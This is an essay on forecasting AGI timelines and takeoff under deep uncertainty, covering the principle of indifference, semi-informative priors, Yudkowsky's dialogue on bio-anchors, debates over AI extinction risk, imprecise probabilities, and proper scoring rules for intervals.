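The forecaster widened her interval to sound less sure, but she now gives AGI a one-in-five chance of arriving within three years, which many people would find alarming. She also gives a wait of more than 50 years about ten times the probability she did before. Her wider forecast gives a government more reason to prepare for early AGI than her original one did.

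Widening can also go too far. If she made the original spread ten times as large, she would give AGI about a 13% chance of arriving by tomorrow. She doesn't believe that, so such a wide forecast leaves out something she knows.

Being unsure didn't require her to keep the median fixed. She might keep the mean fixed instead, if she had planned around the average wait. Or she might be confident that AGI has only a 10% chance of arriving within four years, and widen her interval only toward later dates.

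| Doubled spread, with this kept fixed | Median | Within 3 years | More than 50 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median of 10 years | 10 years | 20% | 13% |
| Mean of 13 years | 4.6 years | 38% | 5% |
| 10% chance within 4 years | 25 years | 7% | 31% |

All three forecasts are equally wide on the log scale, but the chance they give of arrival within three years ranges from 7% to 38%. If a forecaster says only that she has doubled her uncertainty, readers can't tell which of the three she means.

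She could also have doubled the distances in years instead of ratios. The original interval extends 6 years below the median and 15 above it, so doubling both would give an interval from 2 years ago to 40 years from now. That scale is clearly wrong here, but the choice is harder when no scale gives an absurd answer.

### Ignorance does not pick the scale

Suppose three people agree that takeoff will last between 1 and 10 years and say they know nothing else about it. The first spreads probability evenly over the duration, the second over its logarithm, and the third over the speed, measured as the fraction of takeoff completed per year.

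| Spread evenly over | Chance that takeoff lasts under 2 years | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Duration | 11% | 5.5 years |
| Logarithm of duration | 30% | 3.2 years |
| Speed | 56% | 1.8 years |

Suppose three people each say they know only that takeoff will last between 1 and 10 years. The first spreads probability evenly over the duration, so the chance that takeoff lasts less than two years is 1/9, or 11%. The second spreads it evenly over the logarithm of the duration, which gives each doubling the same probability, and gets 30%. The third spreads it evenly over speed, defined as 1 divided by the duration in years. Speeds then range from 0.1 to 1, and those above 0.5 make up 0.5 ÷ 0.9 of that range, or 56%. So people who claim the same ignorance can disagree by a factor of five about the probability that takeoff will last less than two years.

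They have all applied the principle of indifference, which says to give every possibility equal probability when you have no reason to favour any of them. John Maynard Keynes named the principle in 1921 and criticised it with a similar example. If all we know is that a substance's volume per unit of mass lies between 1 and 3, we might think it as likely to be below 2 as above. But its density then lies between 1/3 and 1, and the same reasoning makes it as likely to be below 2/3 as above, which puts the halfway point at a volume of 1.5. Joseph Bertrand had made a related objection in 1889. He asked for the chance that a random chord of a circle is longer than the side of an equilateral triangle drawn inside it, and got 1/2, 1/3 or 1/4 depending on how he chose the chord.

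The usual defence is that real ignorance shouldn't depend on how people describe the quantity. This favours the log scale for takeoff, because the logarithm of speed is the logarithm of duration with its sign reversed, so the second person gets 30% either way. This is a good defence, but it doesn't justify limiting the range to between 1 and 10 years. If the range were 1 month to 100 years, the log scale would give takeoff a 45% chance of lasting less than two years. An even spread on a log scale with no limits isn't a probability distribution, because its total is infinite.

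Takeoff modellers often start with a different quantity, the returns parameter r, and use the feedback equation to convert it into a duration. Someone who spread probability evenly over r from 0.8 to 1.2, with a first doubling of 4.5 months, would get a median of 3.75 years for ten doublings of software. Spreading it evenly over the resulting range of durations instead would give a median of 4.9 years. An even spread is therefore neutral only to the extent that the choice of quantity is justified.

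### Davidson's semi-informative priors

Davidson (2021), in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, tries to forecast AGI from very little information without relying on pure indifference. He defines AGI as software that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, for no more than a human would cost. People have been trying to build it without success since about 1956, when a workshop at Dartmouth College launched the field. Davidson asks what someone who knew little more than this should expect.

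Epoch AI's *Grokking Semi-informative Priors* explains the basic model, which treats every calendar year as a trial with the same unknown chance of success. Each failure is evidence that the chance is low. Laplace's rule is another use of the principle of indifference, since it starts by treating every possible value of that chance as equally likely. After n failures, it gives the next trial a 1/(n + 2) chance of success, which implies that AGI had a 50% chance of arriving in the first year of research.

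Davidson's model lets the forecaster choose a more sensible chance for the first trial. If we call that chance f, the simplest version of the model gives the following chance of at least one success in the next m trials:

m ÷ (1/f − 1 + n + m)

By the end of 2021, 65 years had passed without success since 1956, and 15 more would bring us to the end of 2036. The table also shows the result for someone who thinks serious attempts began only in 2012, when deep learning took off.

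| Chance of success in the first year | AGI by 2036, counting from 1956 | AGI by 2036, counting from 2012 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 (Laplace's rule) | 19% | 60% |
| 1 in 100 | 8% | 12% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1.4% | 1.5% |

With Laplace's rule, the answer depends heavily on the starting date. Setting the first-year chance at 1 in 100 largely removes that problem, but the forecaster then has to justify choosing 1 in 100 over 1 in 1,000, and ignorance is no reason to prefer either. Davidson's central estimate for AGI by 2036 is about 8%, and other plausible inputs give anything from 1% to 18%.

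The question of scale arises again when the forecaster decides what counts as a trial. Besides calendar years, Davidson considers counting researcher-years or the computing power used to develop AI. If total researcher-years doubled between 2021 and 2036, Laplace's rule would give AGI about a 50% chance in that period, compared with 19% if each trial is a calendar year. A commenter on the LessWrong version of Epoch AI's explanation, *Grokking Semi-informative Priors over AI Timelines*, objects that AI research had no clear-cut first trial, so the first trial's chance of success is meaningless.

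That objection seems too strong, because a forecaster who uses the model must at least state which choices produced the number. A bigger limitation is that the model updates only on success or failure. With a first-year chance of 1 in 100, the chance for the next year falls from 1 in 165 at the end of 2021 to 1 in 170 five years later, however much AI has improved. Davidson's estimate is a reasonable starting point for someone with no evidence about progress, but hardly anyone is in that position by 2026.

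### Widening around a discredited number

A forecaster may also keep an estimate as the centre of her interval after the reason for it no longer holds. In *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, Yudkowsky (2021) attacks this habit through an imaginary dialogue between a version of himself, several forecasters and Humbali, a character who sees himself as the champion of humility.

The dialogue opens with the roboticist Hans Moravec. In 1988 he estimated that the human brain performs about 10 trillion operations a second and predicted human-level AI for around 2010, when he expected supercomputers to be that fast. Supercomputers reached that speed in 2008, but human-level AI did not follow. The next forecaster adds up all the computation that evolution used to produce the human brain and gets 10⁴³ operations. Humbali, who had treated Moravec's date as the obvious base rate, now adopts this figure.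 He accepts that it may contain some unknown error, but says the error could equally well go either way. He therefore wants to widen the interval and keep the median at 10⁴³.

The first of Yudkowsky's two objections is that the number is irrelevant. A human brain runs on about 20 watts, but nobody would predict AGI for the year in which computers could draw 20 watts, or centre a wide interval on 20 watts. We can see that brains and computers use energy very differently, and he thinks they use computation just as differently.

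His second objection is that the error had a predictable direction. Someone with no idea how to design a mind would have to rerun evolution. But people who want to build AI look for the method that needs the least computation, and they usually gain knowledge over time. Even in 2006, before anyone knew which method would replace blind search, the replacement was likely to need far less, so Humbali should have lowered the centre of his estimate.

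Widening his interval would have helped Humbali very little. Suppose his 80% interval runs from 10⁴⁰ to 10⁴⁶ operations, and he doubles its width so that it runs from 10³⁷ to 10⁴⁹. Yudkowsky reckoned that the training methods known by 2021 had lowered the estimate by about ten orders of magnitude, to 10³³. The chance of a requirement of 10³³ or less is about 1 in 100,000 under Humbali's original forecast and 1.6% under the widened one. Half of his probability is still above 10⁴³, where he had least reason to put it.

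The dialogue then turns to *Bio Anchors*, and a character representing Open Philanthropy, which commissioned that report, objects. If biological estimates are always too high, the character says, Yudkowsky should have told Moravec to expect AGI before 2010. The character also points out that Yudkowsky can't easily claim both that the estimate is uninformative and that its date is too late. Yudkowsky concedes some of this and revises his position to say that the method gives almost no information about dates, and that he expects earlier ones because of his own separate view of AI. So the directional argument is strong against 10⁴³, but against *Bio Anchors* it depends partly on his other beliefs.

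Holden Karnofsky replied for Open Philanthropy that Cotra had already allowed for cheaper methods. Once developers can afford to build transformative AI by brute force, someone will probably have built it that way or more cheaply, so her date is a soft upper limit. But developers might also lack data or need years of testing, and a claim this dramatic carries a burden of proof. Cotra weighed these considerations against each other and treated her median as a rough central estimate. She had a much better reason for her centre than Humbali had for his, because she had looked for errors in both directions.

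Karnofsky also thought that Moravec had done well for someone forecasting decades ahead, since most people at the time didn't think human-level AI was close. Karnofsky's own median was around 2060, but he didn't ask people to move towards that date if they had independent reasons for expecting AI sooner.

Growth data since then suggest that Yudkowsky was right about the direction of the error. He had warned that even a modest advance within deep learning would invalidate the *Bio Anchors* calculation if it reduced the compute needed much faster than by half every two years. Algorithms have improved by a measured factor of 3 a year, which halves the compute needed every seven or eight months. His guess that scaling up the GPT design would stop producing gains not far beyond GPT-3 was less accurate. AI has since advanced far beyond that level, although developers have also changed how they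 train it.

### Being wrong and maximum entropy

Humbali also makes a more mathematical argument for later dates, based on entropy. A forecast that treats N years as equally likely has an entropy of log₂ N bits, so its entropy rises as it covers more years. Yudkowsky expects AGI sooner than Open Philanthropy does, so he puts more probability on each of the coming years, and his forecast has lower entropy. Humbali concludes that if Yudkowsky might be wrong, he should move towards higher entropy and therefore a later median.

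Yudkowsky asks what Humbali would think of a median of 50,000 years. Humans had existed for at least 50,000 years without building AGI, so someone might guess it would take about another 50,000. This forecast has far more entropy than Humbali's, but it also implies about a 99% chance that AGI won't arrive in the next thousand years, which Humbali has to admit would be overconfident.

He then says that a median of about 30 years expresses as much uncertainty as possible. A later median would mean that AGI probably won't arrive within 30 years, and an earlier one would mean that it probably will, and he considers both claims overconfident. But every forecaster gives AGI a 50% chance of arriving by their own median, so someone with a median of 10 years could make the same argument for 10 years.

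Entropy can rise without moving the median later, as it did when the forecaster with the 10-year median doubled her spread. Entropy also depends on the scale used to measure time. Between 1 and 10 years, the distribution with the most entropy is uniform over duration if time is measured in years, but uniform over the logarithm of duration if it is measured in doublings. Maximising entropy can therefore give any of the three earlier answers, 11%, 30% or 56%, depending on the scale.

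One reader of the dialogue replied that the forecaster's correction should depend on how she went wrong. If she misread some evidence, she should undo the update she based on it, which can make her more confident. For example, someone who thinks she saw a phone fall upwards will become less sure about gravity, but she should regain her confidence once she learns it was a trick. If the forecaster misjudged how strongly some evidence supports a view, she should check whether she tends to overrate or underrate evidence of that kind.

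The most common mistake in forecasting is failing to think of the right possibility. Allowing for this usually widens an interval, because the forecast has to make room for surprises. But a forecaster may still be able to predict something about possibilities she can't describe, such as that future methods will be cheaper than present ones. She should add the extra probability where surprises are likely, so it may not be equal on both sides.

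On this view, a forecaster in doubt should move back towards simple patterns rather than maximum entropy. If she started with maximum entropy over everything that could happen, she would never learn. She would treat every sequence of ten coin tosses as equally likely, so after nine heads in a row she would still give the tenth toss a 50% chance of heads. To learn that the coin is biased, she must start with extra probability on simple patterns such as "this coin nearly always lands heads".

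This is a better account of doubt than Humbali's, but it won't settle disputes about takeoff. The sceptics and the concerned participants in the 2023 study of AI risk already started from different simple patterns, so returning to those patterns could leave the two groups further apart.

Yudkowsky does correct for his own errors in one way, by moving his dates slightly later because events have tended to happen more slowly than he guessed. Other people can dispute that correction because it has a direction and is based on his record. The question "What if you're wrong?" contains no specific claim to dispute, and he complains that it sounds just as forceful after a forecaster has made every correction she can think of.

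### From "nobody can know" to "it will be fine"

Humbali thinks uncertainty should make people expect AGI later, while others think it should make people worry less. The economist Tyler Cowen (2023), in *There Is No Turning Back on AI*, argues that nobody can foresee the long-term effects of a radical new technology. No one in Gutenberg's time had any real idea what the printing press would bring. It led to the scientific revolution and, in Cowen's view, helped cause the wars of religion. He recommends "radical agnosticism" about AI, which means treating every specific scenario, including human extinction, as unlikely.

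Cowen expects AI to bring great upheaval and a lot of harm, though he thinks the good will considerably outweigh it, and he has funded work on alignment. His best argument is that no option lets people keep the world they are used to. He thinks American dominance and the long absence of radical technological change were both going to end at some point, so refusing AI would leave people facing an unpredictable future without AI's benefits, which might include help with other threats to humanity.

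He also thinks that arguing about the future makes people too pessimistic. It is easy to describe how everything could be destroyed, and hard to describe how a thriving world would fit together, so the longer people talk, the worse the future looks. This has the same form as Yudkowsky's argument about 10⁴³, since it identifies an error and gives its direction. It is an empirical claim, though, and the 2023 study doesn't support it, since eight weeks of discussion made neither group much more pessimistic. (The concerned participants might already have talked themselves into pessimism before the study began.)

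Alexander answered in Astral Codex Ten's *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy*. The fallacy is to reason that because we have no idea what will happen, things will be fine. He says people had reasoned this way about timelines for years, treating ignorance of when AGI would arrive as a reason to think it was far away. As a counterexample, he imagines astronomers spotting a hundred-mile-long alien starship approaching Earth. Few people would be reassured by having no idea what it was going to do.

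Alexander considers three interpretations of Cowen's argument. One is that it might rest on a low base rate, since about a hundred major inventions have appeared since agriculture and none has wiped out humanity. But Alexander also counts about a dozen times that a more intelligent human species replaced its predecessor, which would make the base rate close to 100%. Choosing between these comparisons requires an argument, and ignorance is not a reason to prefer either one.

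Cowen may instead be counting scenarios. If the starship could do a hundred different things, and only one is killing everybody, the chance of death might seem to be 1%. But anyone could cut it to 0.5% by thinking of another hundred harmless things for the aliens to do. This is the principle of indifference again, and it fails because people can divide up the possibilities however they like. Finally, Cowen may be giving no weight to a danger that nobody has proved. Alexander compares this with early advice about the coronavirus, when some doctors saw the lack of studies on human transmission as a reason not to worry about it.

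Alexander's rule for total uncertainty, which is to give a statement you know nothing about a 50% chance of being true, has the same weakness. Applied separately to the claims that AI will kill everyone, that it will make everyone rich and that it will change very little, the rule gives probabilities that add up to 150%. Someone has to decide which question to ask first, and that decision largely determines the resulting probabilities. Alexander doesn't use the rule for his own forecast of a 33% chance of human extinction from AI, which he says comes from thinking about the question at length.

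Mowshowitz (2023), in *Response to Tyler Cowen's Existential Risk*, argues that true agnosticism would make the outlook worse. Most possible arrangements of matter contain nothing that people value, he says, so a future picked at random would almost certainly be terrible. This argument also relies on indifference, applied to arrangements of matter instead of inventions. He also gives a better argument that doesn't depend on counting possibilities. The world suits humans because human intelligence has shaped it, he says, and it will stop suiting them if something more intelligent starts shaping it for other purposes. Cowen's agnosticism is a weaker answer to this argument than to a detailed story about extinction, because the argument rests on only one broad claim about what happens when control passes to something else.

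In a 2023 follow-up on his blog, Marginal Revolution, Cowen asked for a peer-reviewed paper with a formal model showing that the risk is high. He thought that if the risk is 99%, or even 30%, someone should be able to model how the parts fit together. He added that the absence of such a paper doesn't make the claims wrong. Richard Ngo, who then worked on governance at OpenAI, replied that he knew of only one peer-reviewed paper making the case for AI risk, and agreed that researchers should have written more. But he doubted that a formal model would help much. He thought the danger deserves investigation if it is a credible hypothesis, whether people put it at 10% or 90%.

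Cowen's argument counts against very confident forecasts of disaster. Someone who puts the chance of disaster at 95% and then decides that nobody can predict the effects of AI should lower that estimate. But someone at 0.1% who decides the same should usually raise theirs, because 99.9% confidence that humanity will survive is also a strong prediction about an unpredictable future. Alexander's reply shows that uncertainty alone can't justify a low estimate, but it doesn't show that the right estimate is near 33%.

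His reply also does little to answer Cowen's point about the alternatives. A 33% risk isn't a sufficient reason to stop if stopping would be just as dangerous. Mowshowitz illustrates the comparison with made-up numbers, a 50% chance that people die if America builds AGI quickly and a 75% chance if China builds it instead. If those numbers were right, Cowen would have a strong case for America going first, unless people could find a third option. But anyone who says that such probabilities are unknowable can't use this comparison to argue for either going ahead or slowing down.

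## Whether deep ignorance should be stated as one probability at all

The forecaster who doubled the spread of her AGI forecast ended up with a 20% chance that AGI arrives within three years. Her curve gives an equally exact figure for every other period, however little she knows. Some philosophers and statisticians think this is the wrong way to express deep ignorance. They think she should give a range of probabilities, such as 5% to 40%, without picking any number inside it.

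### Knight's distinction

In 1921, the economist Frank Knight distinguished risk from uncertainty, now called Knightian uncertainty. A roulette player faces risk because he can calculate the odds, and so does a car insurer, which can estimate them from records of thousands of similar drivers. Someone wondering how airlines will be doing in thirty years faces uncertainty, because he can't calculate the odds and has no useful record to estimate them from.

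Knight allowed a third kind of probability, an estimate, for cases where people have no valid way to classify past instances. Alexander's 33% chance of extinction from AI would be an estimate in this sense. Some people conclude that nobody should put a number on such events, but Knight didn't go that far. It is harder to say whether an estimate based on so little evidence should be a single number.

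### A set instead of a number

Theories of imprecise probability represent a person's belief by a set of probability distributions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) compares the set to a committee whose members each have a complete and exact distribution. An event's lower probability is the lowest that any member gives it, and its upper probability is the highest. If the committee's probabilities for a takeoff of less than a year run from 5% to 40%, its probabilities for a takeoff of a year or more run from 60% to 95%.

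This range differs from a credible interval, which a forecaster with a single distribution can give for how long takeoff will last. The range from 5% to 40% contains probabilities for one event, and the forecaster who gives it doesn't say how likely each is to be right. If she thought they were all equally likely, she could average them to get a single probability, 22.5%.

When new evidence arrives, every member updates in the usual way. Suppose they all agree that some finding is five times as probable if takeoff lasts less than a year as if it lasts longer. The lowest probability of a takeoff that short rises from 5% to 21%, and the highest from 40% to 77%. The range grows from 35 percentage points to 56, even though the members agree on how strongly the evidence favors a short takeoff.

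### What a range from 5% to 40% settles

Suppose a government accepts the original range, and a takeoff of less than a year would do 100 units of harm without preparation. The government has four options, with invented costs. Each option's expected loss is its cost plus the probability of a fast takeoff multiplied by the harm that would remain.

| Option | Cost | Harm if takeoff is fast | Expected loss at 5% | Expected loss at 40% |
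|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0 | 100 | 5 | 40 |
| Emergency plan | 1 | 70 | 4.5 | 29 |
| Emergency plan and strict limits on AI research | 11 | 20 | 12 | 19 |
| Permanent halt to AI development | 45 | 0 | 45 | 45 |

*Decision making under uncertainty using imprecise probabilities* (2018) compares several rules for choosing. Under one rule, maximality, the government rejects an option if every member of the committee thinks the same alternative is better. It therefore rejects doing nothing, because the emergency plan is better at any probability above 3.3%, and the permanent halt, because doing nothing is better across the whole range. The rule permits either the plan alone or the plan with limits, since only members who put the probability above 20% favour the limits. Isaac Levi, a philosopher who did much to develop this approach, would permit any option that at least one member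 ranks first, which gives the same answer here.

The other rule, Γ-maximin (gamma-maximin), is to choose the option whose largest expected loss is smallest. The largest expected losses are 40, 29, 19 and 45, so the government adopts the plan with limits. In this example, it makes the same choice as it would if it were certain that the probability was 40%, and the lower probabilities have no influence. But the rule doesn't always favour restrictions. If the limits also did 25 units of harm in a slower takeoff, by delaying useful technology, the largest expected loss for the plan with limits would be about 36, and the government would choose the plan alone.

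A forecaster with a single probability could choose easily. At 15% she would want the plan alone, and at 25% she would add the limits. The committee's disagreement shows that the choice depends on whether the probability is above or below 20%, which the evidence hasn't settled. The finding with a Bayes factor of 5 would raise even the lowest member to 21% and so settle the choice in favour of the limits. A finding with a factor of 3 in the other direction would rule the limits out by lowering the highest member to 18%, but it would also lower the lowest member to below 2%, which would make doing nothing permissible again.

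Being undecided in this way is different from being indifferent. Someone at exactly 20% is indifferent between the two remaining options and would choose the plan alone if it became slightly cheaper, but the committee would still be divided.

### The case for a range

The philosopher James Joyce bases his argument on a distinction between the balance of evidence and its weight. Suppose one coin has come up heads in about half of a hundred tosses, and nobody has tossed a second coin, which may be biased. A forecaster might give both a 50% chance of heads, but she has much more evidence about the first. With imprecise probabilities, she can keep 50% for the first coin and give the second a range.

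Defenders of single probabilities can partly answer this by saying that the weight of the forecaster's evidence shows in how much new evidence changes her probability. If she starts by treating all biases as equally likely, one more head moves her probability from 50% to about 50.5% for the first coin and to 67% for the second. But if she maximises expected value, she still has no reason to prefer a bet on the first coin, though many people do prefer it.

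Levi also thought that even people who reason perfectly could be right to give ranges. Declining to give a definite number, he wrote, can come from "a very clear and cool judgment" that the evidence doesn't support one, in which case better introspection or a faster computer wouldn't help. The statistician Peter Walley agreed that beliefs should be indeterminate when there is little evidence. Someone who gives a fast takeoff a probability of exactly 20% must regard at least one side of any bet on it as acceptable. If she gives a range from 5% to 40% instead, she can refuse both sides of a bet whose odds fall within that range.

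People's choices offer some support for using ranges. Daniel Ellsberg imagined an urn with 30 red marbles and 60 that are blue or yellow in unknown proportions. Many people would rather bet on red than on blue, but would rather bet on "blue or yellow" than on "red or yellow". No single set of probabilities fits both choices, because the first implies that red is more probable than blue and the second implies that it is less probable. Both choices make sense for someone who gives blue a range from 0 to 2/3 and dislikes betting on unknown odds. But they also make sense for someone who suspects that whoever filled the urn is trying to cheat them, so they don't prove that people think in ranges.

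Imprecise probability also helps when a forecaster has no reason to choose one scale over another. The forecaster can keep three distributions, which spread probability evenly over the duration of takeoff, the logarithm of that duration, and the speed of takeoff. Together they give takeoff an 11% to 56% chance of lasting less than two years.

Levi applied the same idea to groups whose members disagree. Averaging their probabilities can make two events dependent even when every member thinks they are independent. Suppose one forecaster gives each of two independent events a 1/3 chance, and another gives each a 2/3 chance. The average is 1/2 for each event but 5/18, or about 28%, for both together, instead of the 25% that independence would imply. This dependence can be reasonable, because if one event happens, that is a reason to trust the second forecaster more about the other. But unlike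 the average, a set containing both forecasts represents what each forecaster thinks.

### Elga's two bets

Elga (2010), in *Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp*, argues that a perfectly rational person would always have exact probabilities. His example is a person who cares only about money and whose probability for rain tomorrow is the whole range from 10% to 80%. She knows in advance that she will be offered two bets, one immediately after the other.

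- Bet A loses $10 if it rains and wins $15 if it doesn't.
- Bet B wins $15 if it rains and loses $10 if it doesn't.

If she accepts both bets, she gains $5 whether or not it rains. Bet A is worth taking if the probability of rain is below 60%, and Bet B if it is above 40%, so anyone with a single probability will accept at least one of them. But her range of probabilities runs from below 40% to above 60%. Under a permissive rule such as maximality, she may refuse each bet when it is offered and miss the guaranteed $5.

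She could avoid this by betting as if her probability were 45%, the midpoint of her range, but she thought the evidence didn't justify choices that exact. She could also let her first choice narrow her range, but Elga thinks this is absurd, because putting on a raincoat would then make her more confident of rain. Finally, she could judge the two choices as a sequence, or plan to accept Bet B after refusing Bet A. Elga replies that Bet B has the same consequences whether or not anyone offered her Bet A, so someone who cares only about money has no reason to treat it differently.

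Elga later accepted that his argument doesn't work against every rule. In *Errata for Subjective probabilities should be sharp* (2012), he agrees that someone who uses the worst-case rule and thinks ahead will take both bets. She expects that if she refuses Bet A, she will also refuse Bet B and gain nothing, but if she accepts Bet A, she will want Bet B too, because the two together guarantee a profit. But this rule can lead her to pay to avoid learning something relevant.

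In *Should subjective probabilities be sharp?* (2014), Bradley and Steele argue that Elga's assumptions are too strong and that people with imprecise probabilities can make reasonable sequences of choices. In *Subjective Probabilities Need Not Be Sharp*, Chandler finds that some imprecise theories satisfy a slightly weaker version of Elga's principle, and that Elga gives no good reason to insist on the stronger one.

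The bets still show a practical danger in permissive rules. The government in the takeoff example could impose its limits one year and abandon them the next, accepting their drawbacks without getting much protection. To avoid this, it would need to consider its choices together, as Elga's bettor would. But we can't conclude from a bad decision rule that the evidence supports a single number.

Grilo (2026) cites this argument in *Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp*, a forum post named after Elga's paper, against the claim that impartial altruists have no justification for preferring any action over another. Grilo sees no reason to worry about that claim because it relies on imprecise probabilities.

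### Ranges that grow and ranges that never move

The philosopher Roger White's objection concerns a fair coin. Someone picks a claim you know nothing about. If the claim is true, he writes it on the heads side and its denial on the tails side, and if it is false, he does the reverse. He then paints the coin so that you can't tell which side is heads but can still read the writing. Before the toss, your probability for heads is 0.5. The coin lands with the claim facing up, so it has landed heads if and only if the claim is true. Since your probability for the claim runs from 0 to 1, your probability for heads now does too.

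Your probability of heads would have widened in the same way if the denial had faced up. This widening is called dilation, and it seems strange that looking at the coin makes you less certain about heads whichever side you see. White argues that if you know your probability will soon be a range from 0 to 1, it should be that range now.

Joyce's defenders answer that the two results lead to different beliefs, even though the ranges look the same. A committee member who gives the claim a 30% chance will give heads 30% if the claim faces up and 70% if the denial does. Those average to 50%, so no member has done anything wrong. Topey argues in *Coin flips, credences, and the Reflection Principle* that this answer is not enough, because Joyce's account leads to inconsistent beliefs when combined with the principle that people should match their present beliefs to the ones they expect to have later.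 Defenders must therefore either find a good reason to reject the principle or accept an exact probability in White's example.

A bet that wins $20 on heads and loses $10 on tails shows how much dilation can cost. Before you look at the coin, the bet has an expected value of $5. After you look, its worst expected value is a loss of $10, so you would refuse it under the worst-case rule. You would therefore pay almost $5 to bet without looking.

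Evidence can't narrow a set that covers every probability from 0 to 1. Probabilities of exactly 0 and 1 never change, whatever happens. Removing those two doesn't help, because however much finite evidence comes in, some of the other probabilities started close enough to 0 or 1 to stay close. Someone who claimed complete ignorance about takeoff in this sense would still have a range from 0 to 1 after watching years of AI research.

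Walley accepts this as a consequence of starting with a set that contains no information. With a slightly narrower set, a forecaster can learn from evidence. If her range starts at 1% to 99%, a finding with a Bayes factor of 100 raises the lower end to about 50%. But she then has to justify starting at 1% rather than 0.1%, which the same finding would have raised only to about 9%. She now has two exact numbers to justify instead of one. Some philosophers would make the ends of the range vague as well, which is probably closer to how people think but makes the range harder to calculate with.

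Ranges are also hard to score. A strictly proper scoring rule gives a forecaster her best expected score only if she reports what she really believes. *Scoring Imprecise Credences* (Mayo-Wilson and Wheeler, 2016) uses a theorem that no such rule exists for imprecise probabilities. Without one, it is difficult to reward forecasters for reporting an honest range instead of a conveniently wide one.

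### How this enters the AI debate

In 2023 Richard Ngo suggested a way for people to discuss AI without first agreeing about Knightian uncertainty. Some people report the probability their own arguments lead to. Others avoid confident probabilities for unprecedented events, because the hardest part is often knowing which questions to ask. When someone from the first group says AI has a 90% chance of killing everyone, someone from the second may dispute whether anyone can know that.

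Ngo advises the first person to say that she sees very few plausible ways for humanity to survive. The listener might turn that into 10%, 50% or 90%, but they can now discuss her reasons. Ngo thinks this would lose only a little rhetorical force, and that the disagreement about Knightian uncertainty often makes no difference to what people should do. One reader replied that the disagreement is about more than communication, because Cowen's call for agnosticism about AI rests on a different view of how to reason about new technology. Another suggested that forecasters name the circumstances in which their models would fail, which would give listeners something specific to question.

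In an online exchange about *AI 2027*, Anthony DiGiovanni argued that its forecasters had little reason to trust their intuitions about exact inputs, because they had so little feedback on forecasts of AGI. He objected to their settling on an exact median, not to the width of their credible intervals. If a forecaster hesitates between 40 and 50 for some input and can't find a good reason to prefer either, he thinks she should keep the whole range. But he was willing to reject a median of 2060 for AGI in favour of 2030, because he thought progress was clearly too fast for the later date.

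One critic replied that this amounts to refusing to give a median, and that forecasters have done reasonably well on increasingly unusual events. DiGiovanni answered that success at one level of precision doesn't show that the same precision is possible for AGI. A member of the forecast's team agreed that nobody could estimate the inputs very precisely, but thought the model was still valuable because it made the team's reasoning clear. DiGiovanni thought that reporting the imprecision would make the reasoning even clearer.

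For example, a reader of Davidson and Houlden's estimate of r who can't choose between their allowance for limited computing power and Ho and Whitfill's could give r a 20% to 60% chance of being above 1. Averaging these figures to 40% would hide the fact that they differ because of one assumption. The range is more useful here because research on that assumption could narrow it.

### Whether risk probabilities should guide policy

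Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, go further and argue that governments shouldn't rely on these probabilities at all. They accept that people can give probabilities to unique events, but think a government must be able to justify restricting people's freedom. A forecaster could justify a probability with similar past events or a reliable theory. Scientists have some of both for asteroid impacts, because they have observed thousands of small ones and understand the physics. Narayanan and Kapoor think forecasters have neither for extinction caused by AI, and so have to rely on judgement. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament, the middle half of AI experts gave answers from 0.25% to 12%.

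Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that a good track record would reveal who exaggerates small risks. They imagine two forecasters who always know the true probability, but one never gives a forecast below 1%. If the two forecast different events of all kinds, it would take about a hundred million forecasts to show reliably that the one without this limit is better, using a standard logarithmic score. If they forecast the same events, all with true probabilities below 1%, about a thousand would be enough. Even then, skill at forecasting other rare events might not carry over to AI.

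Hickman (2024), in *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment*, answers that probabilities are useful for policy even for rare or unique events. Hickman, who worked at Metaculus, argues that they make forecasters accountable, because people can check who has been right about AI progress, and that they can be used alongside scenarios and qualitative predictions. This is a good argument for forecasting milestones, which Narayanan and Kapoor also support, but a weaker one for forecasting extinction, since no one could check those forecasts afterwards.

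Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to choose policies that suit a range of risk estimates and do more good than harm even if the risk is negligible. They reject restrictions on AI development, which they think would probably increase the risk. A reader of their essay replied that if nobody can estimate the risk, it is hard to be confident that restrictions would raise it, and that policies should also have to work if the risk is high. Narayanan and Kapoor could answer that people can sometimes tell whether a policy will raise or lower a risk without knowing how large the risk is. They also put the burden of proof on those who want to restrict freedom.

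That burden matters even for low-cost precautions. The emergency plan in the takeoff example is worth its cost at every probability from 5% to 40%, so a government that accepts that range should adopt it. But if the risk is negligible and the plan has no other benefits, the government spends one unit and gains nothing. The plan would therefore fail Narayanan and Kapoor's test, even though every committee member supports it.

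## How intervals are scored, and why people make them too narrow

Several scoring rules reward forecasters for giving an honest interval for an unknown quantity, though none does the same for a range of probabilities. These rules penalize width as well as misses, so a forecaster gains nothing by making her interval wider or narrower than she believes it should be. Without such scoring, people nearly always give intervals that are too narrow, often by a large factor.

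### Rules that reward honesty

A scoring rule turns a forecast and an outcome into a number. Suppose a forecaster thinks AI has a 20% chance of reaching some milestone next year, and her score is the probability she gave to whatever happens. If she reports 20%, her expected score is 0.2 × 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.8, or 0.68. If she reports 0%, it is 0.8, so she can raise her expected score by exaggerating her confidence.

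The logarithmic score uses the natural log of that probability instead. Her expected score is −0.50 if she reports 20%, −0.54 if she reports 10% and −0.59 if she reports 40%, so she now expects to do best by reporting what she believes. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, call a rule proper if no forecaster can expect to do better by reporting something she doesn't believe.

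A small change can make a proper scoring rule improper. A forecaster who gives zero probability to something that then happens gets a log score of minus infinity, so the organisers of FluSight, a US government flu-forecasting challenge, made −10 the lowest possible score. Bracher, Ray and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating epidemic forecasts in an interval format*, point out that this made the score improper. A score of −10 corresponds to a probability of about 1 in 22,000, so forecasters lost nothing by giving zero to anything less likely than that and putting the probability elsewhere.

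Counting how often a forecaster's intervals contain the answer isn't a proper scoring rule either. She could get exactly 90% right by giving nine very wide intervals and one very narrow one. Gneiting and Raftery therefore want forecasts to be as concentrated as possible while remaining calibrated.

### Scoring an interval

The interval score combines the two aims:

score = width + (2/α) × distance by which the outcome falls outside

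Here α is the probability that the forecaster leaves outside her interval, and lower scores are better. For a 90% interval, α is 0.1, so missing by one year adds as much to her score as widening the interval by 20 years.

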